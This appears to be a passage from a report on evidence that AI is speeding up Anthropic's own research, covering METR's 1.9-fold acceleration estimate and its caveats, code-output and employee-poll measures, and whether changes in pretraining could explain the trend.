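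Growth looks less steady in Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined for 11 weeks and reported on in findings published on 5 November 2026. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. Its wider range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3.

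METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

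The internal and public records may be compatible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify behind that jump to human research, in a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. So a break in a trend does not by itself show that automated search caused it.

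Measures of researchers' productivity are even less direct. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was of similar quality, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his note. In later informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at around 12-fold, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Progress on the index rose by much less, and none of these measures separates work on data recipes from other work.

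A larger pretraining exponent alone is unlikely to explain a 1.9-fold acceleration. With the growth rates used above, the exponent would have to rise about 2.6-fold, for instance from 0.10 to 0.26, and no language-model experiment on filtering, repetition or precision has found an increase close to that. More likely, many ordinary improvements in pretraining and the later stages of training are arriving sooner than they used to.
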